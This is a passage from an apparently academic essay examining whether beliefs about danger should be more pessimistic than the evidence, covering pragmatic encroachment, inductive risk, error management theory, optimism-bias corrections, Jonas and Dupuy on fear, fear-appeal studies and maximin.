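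This is surely right, but it concerns action. The greater the possible loss, the lower the probability already needed to justify a precaution. Officials could stop the reactor because it has a one in a million chance of killing ten billion people, an expected 10,000 deaths, without believing that it will melt down. Justifying that belief would require a further principle, that one may believe something will happen whenever it is rational to take precautions against it. Pragmatic encroachment doesn't support this principle, because it makes the ability to act on a claim necessary for belief but not sufficient.

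Lowering the bar for belief also leads to contradictions. Suppose a 1% credence is enough to believe that a patient will die, and a doctor has a 2% credence that a dose is fatally high and a 2% credence that it is fatally low. The doctor would have to believe that the dose is both too high and too low. The doctor could take precautions against both without contradiction.

Carter and Peterson worry instead about whose stakes should count. An environmental regulator considers the extinction of an Alaskan salmon species a severe loss, but a construction company may not. If anyone's interests can lower the standard, it will nearly always be low, because almost any damage is severe for somebody. If everyone's interests count equally, Carter and Peterson argue, the average will hardly respond to the actual damage, since developers always play it down and environmental agencies always want to prevent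 it. They mention a $15 million highway project in Texas that stopped for weeks in 2012 after someone spotted a cave spider thought to be extinct.

Steglich-Petersen's *The epistemology of the precautionary principle* replies that any rule based on costs and benefits has to weigh competing interests, and that ordinary politics exists partly to do this. Carter and Peterson answer that the problem they raise arises in formulating the principle, before anyone applies it. Steglich-Petersen's position seems stronger. Counting people's interests equally doesn't require averaging the positions of lobbies, and a reactor that could kill ten billion people affects far more interests than one that could kill ten.

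Both versions of encroachment concern how high a credence must be before it counts as, or justifies, a full belief, so neither changes the credence itself. But lowering that threshold could affect credences indirectly, because people often use their beliefs as premises. If a 0.4% credence leads the staff to believe that the experiment is dangerous, and they then reason as though this were established, they will be willing to give up as much as 1,000 to avoid a danger worth giving up only 4 to avoid, which is a far larger distortion than quadrupling the odds.

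Doubts about an estimate raise a similar problem. Carter and Peterson imagine an estimate that a substance has a one in a billion chance of causing cancer, with only a 1% chance that the estimate is right. Multiplying the two numbers gives one in 100 billion, so the less reliable the estimate, the safer the substance looks. Steglich-Petersen would instead calculate the probability that the substance is safe, because precautionary principles usually place the burden of proof on whoever says that an activity is safe. Simple multiplication, which both sides use only as an illustration, puts that probability at about 1%, apparently leaving a 99% chance of cancer.

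Both products leave out what happens if the estimate is wrong. The probability of cancer is

P(estimate right) × P(cancer if right) + P(estimate wrong) × P(cancer if wrong)

If a wrong estimate would mean a one-in-a-million chance of cancer, the answer is about one in a million. This is much higher than the original figure, but the increase comes from evidence about how such estimates fail and requires no pessimism. Steglich-Petersen himself points out that doubt about an estimate needn't raise the estimated risk. If you read that Baltimore has an 80% chance of thunderstorms, then realise you may have read the forecast for Chicago, the true chance for Baltimore could be higher or lower. The 1% figure is better understood as a sign that nobody has shown the substance to be safe, which may be a good reason to keep it off the market.

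### Can scientists leave the stakes to others?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must make value judgements as part of their work. The evidence is never conclusive, so they have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject a hypothesis. Rudner thought that this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, which Juzaszek retells, we should demand much stronger evidence that a possibly lethal drug is safe than that a machine for stamping belt buckles works properly. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

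Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. His main reason was that one hypothesis can be relevant to many decisions, and a mistake would be more serious in some than in others. For example, a physician treating children and a vet treating monkeys both need to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. They need different levels of assurance, so no single verdict from the laboratory can suit both, but they can both use the same probability.

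Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of confidence involves accepting a further claim about that degree. He seems right about the confidence itself, since otherwise we would need an endless series of acceptances before we could be unsure of anything. But publishing a figure does involve deciding when to stop checking it.

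Heather Douglas gave a more practical reply in 2000, arguing that inductive risk arises throughout a study. Her best-known example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examining the same rat liver slides disagreed about which showed tumours, and any probability calculated from the slides depended on how they classified the borderline cases. Douglas later argued that scientists may use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as reasons to believe a hypothesis.

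Stakes can affect a credence here through the data, but classifying every borderline slide as a tumour isn't reliably cautious. Suppose 9 of 50 exposed rats and 2 of 50 unexposed rats have clear tumours, and each group has another 6 borderline slides. Counting only the clear tumours gives a tumour rate 4.5 times as high in the exposed group. Adding the borderline slides raises the totals to 15 and 8, and the ratio falls below 2. A pathologist who tries to be safe may therefore make the chemical look less harmful by one common measure. It would be better to report the borderline slides separately, or to give results for both classifications.

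Some judgements will remain hidden, because no one can report every choice made in a long study, and readers who need a number today can't redo the analysis. Douglas's argument shows that a reported probability may already reflect someone's view of which errors matter. Jeffrey's proposal still seems the right aim, since people who use the figure will later account for their own stakes and can't correct for a margin they don't know about.

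Statistical conventions have stakes built in too. Many scientists report an effect only if results at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) object that this threshold stays the same however much harm each kind of error would do. *Taking action on developmental toxicity* argues that a rule designed to minimize false positives is the wrong default for chemicals that may harm children. It argues instead for a "preponderance of evidence" standard, under which society would act once the evidence for harm outweighs the evidence against it. These are good objections to treating "not statistically significant" as "safe", but they leave open whether anyone should think harm more likely than the evidence indicates.

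### Peterson's precautionary beliefs

Martin Peterson had proved an impossibility theorem against using the precautionary principle as a decision rule where outcomes may be fatal, and in *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* he tried to save the principle by applying it to full beliefs instead. Elkin lists the three principles that Peterson thinks underlie precautionary reasoning:

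- **Preference for false positives:** it is better to find a harm that isn't there than to miss one that is.
- **The ecumenical principle:** a decision maker should consider the views of all the experts, including those with little influence.
- **Non-monotonicity:** having more information is not always better.

The preference for false positives is appealing, and Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, agrees that extra precaution is justified when false negatives are the worse error. But preferring tests that give more false positives needn't lead to pessimistic beliefs. Suppose that a strict test catches 80% of harmful drugs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, while a looser test catches 95% and wrongly flags 25%. A positive result on the strict test is 16 times as likely for a harmful drug as for a harmless one, but on the looser test it is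 only 3.8 times as likely. A regulator may well choose the looser test, but should then be less alarmed by each positive result.

Non-monotonicity seems to conflict with Good's theorem about the value of free information. Anyone with limited time can have too much information, but Verrax (2012), in *Challenging the Principle of Non-Monotonicity*, quotes Peterson making the bolder claim that ignorance can improve the decisions of "an ideal person" who can process unlimited information almost instantly. Peterson's example is a "veil of ignorance" around a random distribution. The phrase recalls John Rawls's proposal that people should choose the rules of society without knowing their own place in it. If Peterson means that officials treat people more fairly when they don't know who will be harmed, he may be right, but this doesn't support a more pessimistic estimate of the harm.

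Peterson's example of precautionary belief comes from Sweden's regulation of dipyrone (also called metamizole), a painkiller that occasionally causes agranulocytosis, a potentially fatal loss of white blood cells. According to Prescrire's *Sagas*, Sweden withdrew the drug in 1975, later allowed it back and withdrew it for good in 1999. A large international study published in 1986 had been reassuring. It implied an extra risk of 1.1 cases per million users per week, according to the German drug bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief. In Peterson's account, Swedish officials chose to believe that the study did not apply to Swedes.

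Taken literally, this resembles what Clifford's shipowner did, except that the officials erred towards caution. But they also had evidence. *Utilization pattern of metamizole in northern Sweden and risk estimates of agranulocytosis* (2002) examined a cluster of Swedish cases reported between 1996 and 1999. A 2002 analysis cited by Der Arzneimittelbrief put the risk at one case per 1,439 prescriptions. If each prescription lasts a week, 10,000 prescriptions should produce about 0.01 cases at the international rate and about 7 at the Swedish rate. Even two or three cases would have been strong evidence that the international rate was too low for Sweden.

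The Swedish figure had its own weaknesses. It was based on a small number of cases, and critics pointed out that a risk this high would mean many deaths each year in countries such as Spain and Brazil, where the drug is common. Under-reporting might explain part of the gap. Some also suggested that people who had never taken the drug were more susceptible, but several of the Swedish patients had taken it before. Regulators still disagree about dipyrone, and in late 2024 the European Commission decided to keep it on the market.

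The officials could have withdrawn the drug without settling whether Swedes were different. If they had thought there was only a 10% chance that the risk was as high as the Swedish figure, they would have expected about 70 cases per million prescriptions. That may be too many for a painkiller with safer alternatives. With an explicit estimate, they would also have known which evidence could change their minds. Instead, they decided that the study did not apply to Swedes, which gave them less reason to find out whether this was true.

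### When experts disagree

The rules that Peterson attaches to the ecumenical principle aren't especially cautious, because they let an official believe whatever at least one expert believes. The official may side with a single worried expert, but may also believe that a drug is safe when nine experts think it is harmful and one thinks it is safe. The official needs some other reason to side with the worried expert.

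Elkin argues that the rules also conflict with the principle behind them. They allow an official to adopt the view of the most influential experts even when less influential ones believe the opposite, but the ecumenical principle forbids disregarding experts because they lack influence. Peterson could reply that an official who considers every view before picking a side has complied with the principle. Elkin's other complaint, that the resulting belief understates the evidence, is harder to answer. If one expert believes that a treatment works and an equally good one believes that it doesn't, an official who picks a side gives the other expert no weight.

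Peterson avoided probabilities because he feared that combining the experts' opinions would produce a number more precise than the evidence justified. Elkin agrees that averaging does this. When his two experts have credences of 0.3 and 0.9, the average of 0.6 hides how far apart they are and suggests that the evidence favours the treatment. His official instead keeps the whole set, {0.3, 0.9}, and an expert who is unsure can add several numbers to it.

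This removes the false precision, but it ignores how many experts hold each view. If 99 experts say 0.9 and one says 0.3, the set is the same as when they split evenly. One eccentric with a credence of 0.01 widens the set as much as a whole research institute with that credence would. The proposal therefore works best when there are a few experts of similar competence, as in Elkin's example. It also requires someone to decide who counts as an expert.

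The set keeps the most hopeful estimate along with the most worrying one, so it is not pessimistic. A cautious official needs a decision rule that emphasizes the worst estimate, and Elkin suggests two rules for sets of probabilities. His version of the ecumenical principle is a fair way to represent disagreement, but it moves precaution back into the choice of action, where Peterson had tried to do without it.

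### What should a legislature believe?

Juzaszek wants to reconcile two demands on lawmakers, evidence-based regulation and the precautionary principle. Evidence-based regulation requires a legislature to believe what science supports, so it shouldn't believe in body snatchers without evidence of them. The precautionary principle, as a principle about belief, seems to let the legislature believe that something is dangerous before the science is settled. Juzaszek's solution, "political encroachment", is that only evidence can justify the legislature's belief, but political considerations determine how much evidence it needs.

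He gives two reasons to evaluate a legislature's beliefs as well as its laws. Legislatures use beliefs to justify laws, so an unjustified belief can undermine a law. Some philosophers also think that certain beliefs, such as racist ones, are wrong even if nobody acts on them. Neither reason shows that stakes should alter the standard of evidence. A legislature could justify a precautionary law with the belief that a disaster has a 2% chance of happening, and this belief can meet the ordinary standard.

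Juzaszek relies on the philosopher Stephen John, who discusses Britain's mad cow disease crisis of the 1990s. The government had to decide whether to believe that the disease in cattle was connected with a fatal brain disease in people, and whether to slaughter millions of animals or ban beef exports. John argues that policymakers should demand more evidence for a claim when wrongly acting on it would be worse, and less when wrongly failing to act would be worse. Juzaszek treats this as a rule for belief, but John writes about when policymakers should accept a claim, and he reasons from the consequences of acting on it. His argument works at least as well for acceptance, which doesn't require belief.

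If John's rule is about belief, it also faces Jeffrey's problem of the physician and the vet. Funding research into the link between the two diseases costs little, while slaughtering the national herd costs a great deal, so the first requires far less evidence than the second. A government might have enough evidence to believe in the link when it sets the research budget but too little when it considers the slaughter. It can't sensibly change its belief each time it turns from one decision to the other, but it can assign the link a single probability and set a higher threshold for the slaughter than for the research.

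The direction of political encroachment is also uncertain. Juzaszek allows that, depending on the context, high stakes may increase the evidence needed to believe something is safe or reduce the evidence needed to believe it is dangerous. European approval procedures for genetically modified organisms fit the first pattern, since the applicant must show that a product is safe. As in the bank cases, the regulator can refuse permission without believing the product is harmful. Juzaszek associates the second pattern with products that need no prior approval, where the public or the authorities have to demonstrate the risk, and says this pattern promotes innovation. This is puzzling, because reducing the evidence needed to believe products are dangerous would normally make them easier to restrict.

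Juzaszek's asylum example shows what political encroachment would permit. A border agency has to decide whether to believe that an applicant suffered persecution at home. The moral harm of sending back a genuine refugee may lower the standard of evidence, but the political damage from admitting someone whose claim is false may raise it, and he includes a public backlash in that damage. A hostile press campaign could then make the agency unjustified in believing an applicant it was justified in believing a month earlier, even though it had learned nothing new about the applicant. A government might have to consider the backlash when setting asylum policy, but the backlash has no bearing on whether the applicant was persecuted.

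## When an overly pessimistic belief might be useful

A belief more pessimistic than the evidence supports may still do some good. Perhaps limited minds are safer if they exaggerate danger, or people are so optimistic that they need a pessimistic correction, or nobody prepares for a catastrophe until they are convinced it is coming. These are practical arguments for pessimism, based on how the belief affects the people who hold it.

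### Error management theory

According to error management theory, natural selection favours minds that make less harmful mistakes to avoid more harmful ones. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle compare such minds to smoke detectors, which sound too often because a missed fire does far more harm than a false alarm. They use the theory to explain a wide range of findings, including the fear of spiders and the tendency to expect an approaching object to arrive sooner than it does.

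Haselton and Nettle's main illustration is an animal that may have seen a snake. Sticks outnumber snakes nine to one, and moving away from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy. They calculate how strong the evidence must be before the animal should "adopt the belief" that it has seen a snake. If the animal would lose 10 units by ignoring a snake, a likelihood ratio of 0.82 is enough, so the evidence can point slightly towards a stick. If it would lose 50, the ratio can be below 0.2. They describe this as a case in which a stick is over five times more likely than a snake, but that ignores how common sticks are. With the nine-to-one odds included, a stick is about 50 times more likely, and the animal's credence in a snake should be about 2%.

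Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if" it were true. By this definition, an animal can believe that a snake is present while its credence stays at 2%, which would be odd in the ordinary sense of "believe". McKay and Efferson object that the definition conflates belief with behaviour. An animal that moves away at 2% is acting on its threshold probability, as expected utility theory already recommends.

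McKay and Efferson calculate how little credence in a danger is enough for someone to take precautions. Let z be how many times worse it is to miss a danger than to have a false alarm. Someone who always picks the act with the higher expected payoff will take precautions whenever their credence in the danger is above 1 ÷ (1 + z). Real people are less consistent, so the model also covers people who sometimes pick the act with the lower expected payoff, especially when the two payoffs are close. The last column gives the credence at which such people take precautions 90% of the time, for one level of inconsistency that McKay and Efferson use.

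| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Credence needed, consistent chooser | Credence needed, inconsistent chooser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 5 | 17% | 29% |
| 10 | 9% | 16% |
| 20 | 5% | 8% |

McKay and Efferson show that the same caution can come from at least three different beliefs: that the danger is likely, that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, or that it is much worse.

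A false belief is an improvement only if something prevents people from forming an accurate one. McKay and Efferson suggest that updating beliefs accurately might use too much of the brain's resources, or that getting better at one kind of judgement might make people worse at another. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with some evolutionary psychologists' view that the mind consists of separate specialised systems, because selection could then improve each system independently. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (2013), Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues agree that a biased belief can be optimal, and suggest that a theory of such beliefs may have to explain how the constraints evolved.

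A laboratory can face a similar constraint. Suppose its rules require shutting down an experiment only when the probability of danger reaches 2%, although the right threshold is 0.5%. A safety officer who quadruples the estimated odds of danger will get the right decision. This seems the best case for pessimistic updating, but it depends on nobody being able to change the rule. Unlike evolution, which may be unable to redesign a brain, a director can usually lower the threshold to 0.5%, and the officer can ask for that without misstating the danger.

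McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, looked for false beliefs that natural selection favoured for their own sake. One candidate came from the philosopher Stephen Stich, who pointed out that an animal loses little by avoiding safe food and may die if it eats poison. McKay and Dennett reply that the animal needn't believe the food is poisonous to avoid it. People look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure nothing is coming, and if they had to bet their lives, they might well bet that the road was clear.

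A harder case is the belief that gods punish cheats, which could keep people honest if the harm from getting caught is much greater than the gain from cheating. Accurate beliefs and cautious habits would have the same effect, but McKay and Dennett allow that it may have been easier for evolution to reuse an existing religious belief. They think only positive illusions pass their test, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities or prospects, and these don't support the case for pessimism because they are optimistic.

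### An experiment with unequal errors

The experiment by Efferson and colleagues, with 670 participants in Zurich, shows how cautious people can be without exaggerated beliefs. In each round, a die roll set the hidden state to red with probability 1/3 or blue with probability 2/3. Participants each saw a private signal that was right 60% of the time, then guessed the colour. In some sessions, they gained 3 Swiss francs for a right guess and lost 3 for a wrong one. In others, both amounts doubled to 6 if the state was red, so missing red was twice as bad as missing blue. Doubling the stakes for red raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%.

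Someone with accurate beliefs would put the probability of red at about 43% after a red signal and 25% after a blue one. If the two errors are equally bad, that person, working alone, should guess blue every time. If missing red is twice as bad, they should guess red whenever its probability is above 33%, which means following their signal and guessing red about 47% of the time. Guesses of red should therefore have risen by about 47 percentage points, and they actually rose by about 42. Participants guessed red more often than they should have under both sets of stakes, and it is unclear why, but making it worse to miss red didn't add to the excess.

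The prime that had no detectable effect was a difference in wording. Some participants were told "we will punish you" for a wrong guess when the state was red, while others were told only that their income would fall.

The accompanying model shows how strong a bias must be to mislead people for good. Suppose someone thinks her signals are right with probability q, but in safe conditions they are right only with probability q − a. When there is no danger, her credence in danger will still rise, on average, whenever it is below

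a ÷ (2q − 1)

The forest walker thought that her signals were right 80% of the time, but when there was no snake they were right only half the time. Here a is 0.3, so an average signal raises her credence that there is a snake if that credence is below 50% and lowers it if it is above. If she thought her signals were right 90% of the time but they were right 80% of the time, the threshold would be only 12.5%. A mild bias like this would stop her from becoming sure that the path is safe, but her larger fears would tend to shrink.

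Groups can also become too cautious without anyone being biased. In some sessions, participants could see earlier participants' guesses. When some errors were worse than others, these groups tended to settle on one colour, and in the simulations some groups of unbiased people settled on the wrong one. A whole institution might be overcautious for the same reason.

### Do severe outcomes seem more likely?

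In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) asked people for probabilities because choices are indirect evidence of belief. Participants saw a grid of more than 2,000 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree, and estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple. Some were told that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, others that they were only sour. Everyone in an experiment saw the same grids, but those told about poison gave higher estimates. The effect appeared in three experiments with about 400 participants in total, but it was small, explaining 2% to 9% of the variation between participants.

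Severity mattered only when someone could act on the estimate. In another experiment, all the bad apples were poisonous. Some participants read that the farmer had no way left to protect his daughter, while others read that he wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence. The second group gave higher estimates. An experiment about debris from military aircraft gave a similar but less clear result, because the overall test of whether control changed the effect of severity was not significant.

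Harris and colleagues conclude that severity doesn't inflate probabilities directly. People raise an estimate to guard against the worse mistake, so they have no reason to raise it when nothing depends on it. This could be pessimistic updating or a bias in reporting. A participant might think the chance of poison is 13% and tell the farmer 18% to be safe. Paying participants for accuracy would help separate the two. Either way, the farmer ends up with an inflated number, and he will count the severity of the poison twice if he uses that number to weigh his daughter's life against the risks of the fence.

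### Learning under threat

Threat may also change how people learn. Several studies have found that people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad news. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) tested whether this changes when people feel threatened. They told 19 participants that they would have to give a filmed speech on a surprise topic to a panel of judges. Another 16 expected only to write a short essay that nobody would judge.

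Participants then estimated their own chances of suffering each of 40 misfortunes, such as burglary or card fraud. After each estimate they saw the average risk for people like them, and later they estimated their own risk again. An average below their first estimate counted as good news, and one above it counted as bad news. Participants in the essay group responded more closely to good news than to bad. The speech group showed no such difference, because they responded more to bad news than the essay group did and about the same to good news.

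The researchers found a similar pattern among 28 firefighters on duty in Colorado. Those who reported more anxiety favored good news less, with a correlation of −0.51. One analysis also linked anxiety to a weaker response to good news, so fear may sometimes do more than balance people's responses to good and bad news. But the researchers didn't manipulate the firefighters' anxiety, so other differences between them may explain the result. As a group, the firefighters still changed their estimates by about 9 percentage points more after good news than after bad.

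Researchers dispute whether this task measures optimism at all. Shah and colleagues argued in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* (2016) that perfectly rational people can appear optimistic on it. Suppose a woman thinks the average risk of burglary is 20%, but puts her own at 10% because she lives on the fifth floor. She then learns that the average is 15%. The task counts this as bad news because 15% is higher than her 10%. But the average is lower than she thought, so she should lower her own estimate, perhaps to 7.5%. The researchers would record her as moving the wrong way after bad news. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* sorts news in the same way, so it faces the same objection.

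Garrett and colleagues reply that earlier studies found the bias even when researchers sorted the news by people's estimates of the average risk, or asked people for the chance that an event would not happen. Garrett's team also assigned people to the speech or the essay at random, so inaccurate average risks can't explain the difference between the groups. This is a reasonable defence, but threat may have changed how the task sorted the news. The speech group gave lower first estimates for the events that later counted as good news. The main result held after an adjustment for this, but it isn't very secure, because the study had 35 participants and the analysis included several other adjustments.

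The scores are also hard to interpret. The main score is the correlation between how wrong a person's first estimate was and how far they moved it. Someone who always moves a tenth of the way towards the correct figure gets the same perfect score as someone who always moves all the way. A low score could therefore mean that a person's revisions are erratic rather than small. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* instead divides each revision by the size of the original error to measure how far people move. Studies that use different scores may not measure the same thing.

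Even if the finding holds, it does little to support pessimism. Garrett and colleagues suggest that balanced learning is useful in dangerous places because it gives a more accurate view of risk. Their participants' first estimates were also about right on average, so the experiment doesn't show that calm people underestimate danger in general.

### Correcting known optimism

The case for raising an estimate is much stronger when records show that similar estimates have been too low. In 2002 the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large public projects for the UK Treasury and found that planners had regularly underestimated costs and delays. The Treasury now tells planners to increase their estimates to correct for "optimism bias". For construction costs, its guidance gave an upper figure of 24% for standard buildings, 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for equipment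 and development projects. Planners start from the upper figure and reduce it as they show they have dealt with the causes of past overruns.

Adding this uplift is calibration rather than pessimistic updating, because its size depends on how wrong earlier estimates were, not on how bad an overrun would be. If the records showed that planners usually overestimated costs, the same method would lower their estimates. Someone who inflates a risk because it is frightening never has a reason to lower it.

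An uplift can be larger than calibration requires. Guidance that Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI wrote for the Department for Transport in 2004 gave different uplifts for different levels of risk. For rail projects, adding 40% left an even chance of going over budget, while adding 57% cut that chance to 20%. If planners estimate a railway at £100 million, £140 million is a fair middle estimate and £157 million a conservative one. A minister may sensibly set aside £157 million, but shouldn't expect the railway to cost that much. An expected-utility calculation needs the average cost, which will be higher than the middle estimate if a few projects go far over budget.

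The correction also has to match the person who made the estimate. Suppose a careful planner has already studied past railways and raised the estimate to £140 million. If the Treasury adds another 40%, the estimate becomes £196 million, which the costs of past railways don't support. Planners who expect the uplift might also lower their first estimates to make room for it. The Treasury would have to keep comparing estimates with final costs to know whether 40% was still right.

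For the same reason, believing that people are generally too optimistic doesn't justify raising every estimate of danger. Haselton and Nettle expect people to be too fearful of threats from outside and too hopeful about what they can control. They cite a study in which people thought they were less likely than average to have a car accident as drivers but not as passengers. A laboratory's staff might likewise underestimate accidents in their own experiments and overestimate sabotage by outsiders. Doubling both estimates might improve the first but would make the second worse.

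### Jonas and the duty to be afraid

Accurate beliefs are no use if nobody acts on them. Hans Jonas addressed this problem in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (first published in German in 1979). He thought modern technology had given people power over the distant future, but their feelings hadn't adapted, because harm to people who don't exist yet doesn't automatically frighten anyone. Jonas therefore proposed that we have a duty to imagine the long-term effects of what we do, and a duty to let ourselves feel an appropriate fear of them. He called this a heuristics of fear because he believed people see the value of something most clearly when they imagine losing it.

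Neither duty requires a false belief. Someone can picture a flooded city in detail and still think the chance of a flood is 1%. Jonas goes further and says that prophecies of doom deserve more attention than prophecies of bliss. Some of his reasons are ordinary evidence. He points out that evolution works through small steps and can withstand many failures, while technology takes large steps and gains a momentum that makes mistakes hard to correct. If he is right about that, an honest estimate of the danger should already be higher.

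His other main reason is that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. He concludes that we should treat a doubtful but possible catastrophe as certain when deciding what to do. This is acceptance, as in Cheney's rule, and like that rule it justifies too much spending on remote dangers.

Fear could make that flaw worse. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that people feeling strong emotion neglect probabilities and exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures. A frightened official may respond to a one-in-a-million risk much as they would to a one-in-a-hundred risk. To follow Jonas safely, the official would have to use fear to start an inquiry and then base spending on the probabilities.

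### Dupuy's fated catastrophe

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks the problem Jonas described is deeper than a lack of feeling. In his 2002 book *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, he argues that people often know a catastrophe is coming but don't believe what they know. It seems impossible until it happens, and afterwards it seems inevitable. More information won't help if people can't believe it. Dupuy's remedy, which he calls enlightened doomsaying, is to regard the future catastrophe as fixed and to look back at the present from after it has happened. He hopes this will make the catastrophe real enough to people that they prevent it.

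The difficulty is that a successful prophecy of this kind is false. The biblical prophet Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall, its people repented, and God spared the city. Suppose an engineer thinks that a dam has a 50% chance of failing if nobody repairs it and a 1% chance if somebody does. The council will order repairs only if she puts the chance of failure at 10% or more. No number she announces can be correct, because any figure of 10% or more leads to repairs, which make the true chance 1%, and any lower figure leaves the dam unrepaired, with a true chance of 50%.

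She can avoid the problem by giving both probabilities of failure, 50% without repairs and 1% with them. This warning stays true whatever the council does and gives it a reason to act. The doomsayer has an advantage only if the council would ignore this honest warning but act on a claim that the dam is certain to fail. Some councils may behave this way, and announcing certain failure to them would save lives, at least the first time.

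Dupuy answers the paradox by leaving the catastrophe slightly uncertain. He thinks we should see it as our destiny, but one that an accident might let us escape. His model is nuclear deterrence, which he thinks worked because nuclear war seemed fated to both sides, not because either side chose peace. Leaving room for escape makes the prophecy less plainly false, but also less distinctive. If the catastrophe might not happen, we can ask how likely it is, and the probability may be much too low to call it destiny.

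Treating a catastrophe as fated also removes the reason for preventing it. The threshold probability assumed that a precaution would remove the whole danger. More generally, a precaution that costs C is worth taking if

(probability of the loss without it − probability of the loss with it) × size of the loss > C

For the dam, the difference is 49 percentage points. If the council believes that the dam will fail with or without repairs, both probabilities are 100%, the difference is zero, and repairs are a waste of money. The council could still justify paying for an evacuation. Dupuy replies that the future can be fixed and still depend on what we do, much as the Stoics held that a patient might be fated to recover by calling a doctor. But to see any point in repairs, the council has to think that the dam might stand if repaired, and it can't think this while being certain that the dam will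 fail.

It is also hard to deceive oneself like this for long. McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that secretly sets itself ten minutes fast to give its owner extra time. It works until the owner finds out and starts subtracting the ten minutes. A council that decides to believe in doom because the belief is motivating knows from the start that the belief is exaggerated, and can discount it in the same way.

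### What frightening messages do

Psychologists have tested the effect of fear on behaviour for decades, mostly with warnings about health. In a 1965 experiment at Yale, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also got a map showing the health centre and a request to plan when they would go. The more frightening booklets made students more worried and keener to get vaccinated, but no more likely to do it. About 28% of the students who got the map and the request were vaccinated, compared with about 3% of those who didn't.

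Later evidence is more favourable to frightening messages. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 248 groups totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, about 0.3 standard deviations, and the paper found no circumstances in which they backfired. The messages worked better when they included assurance that people could do something about the danger, and when the goal was a single action instead of a lasting change.

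*Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) was less encouraging. It found that threat changed behaviour only when people were highly confident that they could deal with it. The review included only experiments that varied both the threat and this confidence, and that measured actual behaviour. Very few experiments met that standard, so its result is less precise than Tannenbaum's, but it is more relevant to whether fear makes people act. Both reviews suggest that a warning should come with a workable remedy, which a prophecy of certain doom rules out.

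These experiments compare more and less frightening messages. They don't directly test pessimistic beliefs, since a frightening message can be accurate. A picture of a diseased lung may scare even a smoker who already overestimates the risk of cancer. Most of the experiments also concern individuals protecting their own health, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to governments preparing for a catastrophe over many years. But they suggest that before the engineer exaggerates, she should try showing the council a map of the streets that would flood, telling it that the chance is 50%, and presenting a repair plan that would reduce the chance to 1%.

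## Precautionary principles as rules for action

The engineer would have less reason to exaggerate if the council had agreed in advance how to act on serious but uncertain dangers. Precautionary principles are proposals for such an agreement. Most consist of a damage condition, an evidence condition and a remedy. If an activity threatens severe enough damage, and the evidence for the threat is strong enough, officials should apply the remedy. They can do this without believing the damage is more likely than the evidence suggests.

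The best-known versions fill in these parts differently. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is more demanding. It calls for precautionary measures even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. An official who took no precautions because of the expense might comply with the Rio Declaration but not with the Wingspread Statement.

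A principle can have all three parts and still be absurd. *Unifying 'the' Precautionary Principle?* (Rechnitzer 2022) gives the example of banning any activity that could conceivably cause the slightest harm. A defensible principle therefore needs an argument for how bad the damage must be, how strong the evidence must be and how burdensome the remedy may be.

### Maximin

The simplest rule philosophers have proposed is maximin, which is to choose the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It requires a ranking of outcomes but no probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two options. The first leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and the second leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the probabilities would be wise to follow maximin and choose the second option, giving up the chance of an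 extra $50.

In other cases the rule is far too cautious. Suppose one act yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. A follower of maximin takes the 7 or 6, even if the 15 has a 99% chance. Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

1. The decision makers have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
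3. The options they would reject have outcomes they cannot accept.
4. The threats are realistic.

Gardiner thinks that buying insurance meets these conditions, and that climate change does too.

The philosopher Jon Elster defends maximin for cases where the alternatives have equally good best outcomes. Maximin differs from Cheney's rule, even though Elster describes it as acting as if the worst were bound to happen. A follower of maximin considers the worst case for each act separately, and no single belief about the world need fit all of these cases. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, and each has a drug that cures it but kills anyone with the other disease. A third drug gives slight relief in either case. If a cure is worth 10, slight relief 1 and death 0, a doctor who follows maximin prescribes the third drug. That choice cannot maximize expected utility, whatever the doctor believes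 about which disease the patient has. One of the diseases must have a probability of at least 50%, so the drug for it has an expected utility of at least 5, compared with 1 for the third drug.

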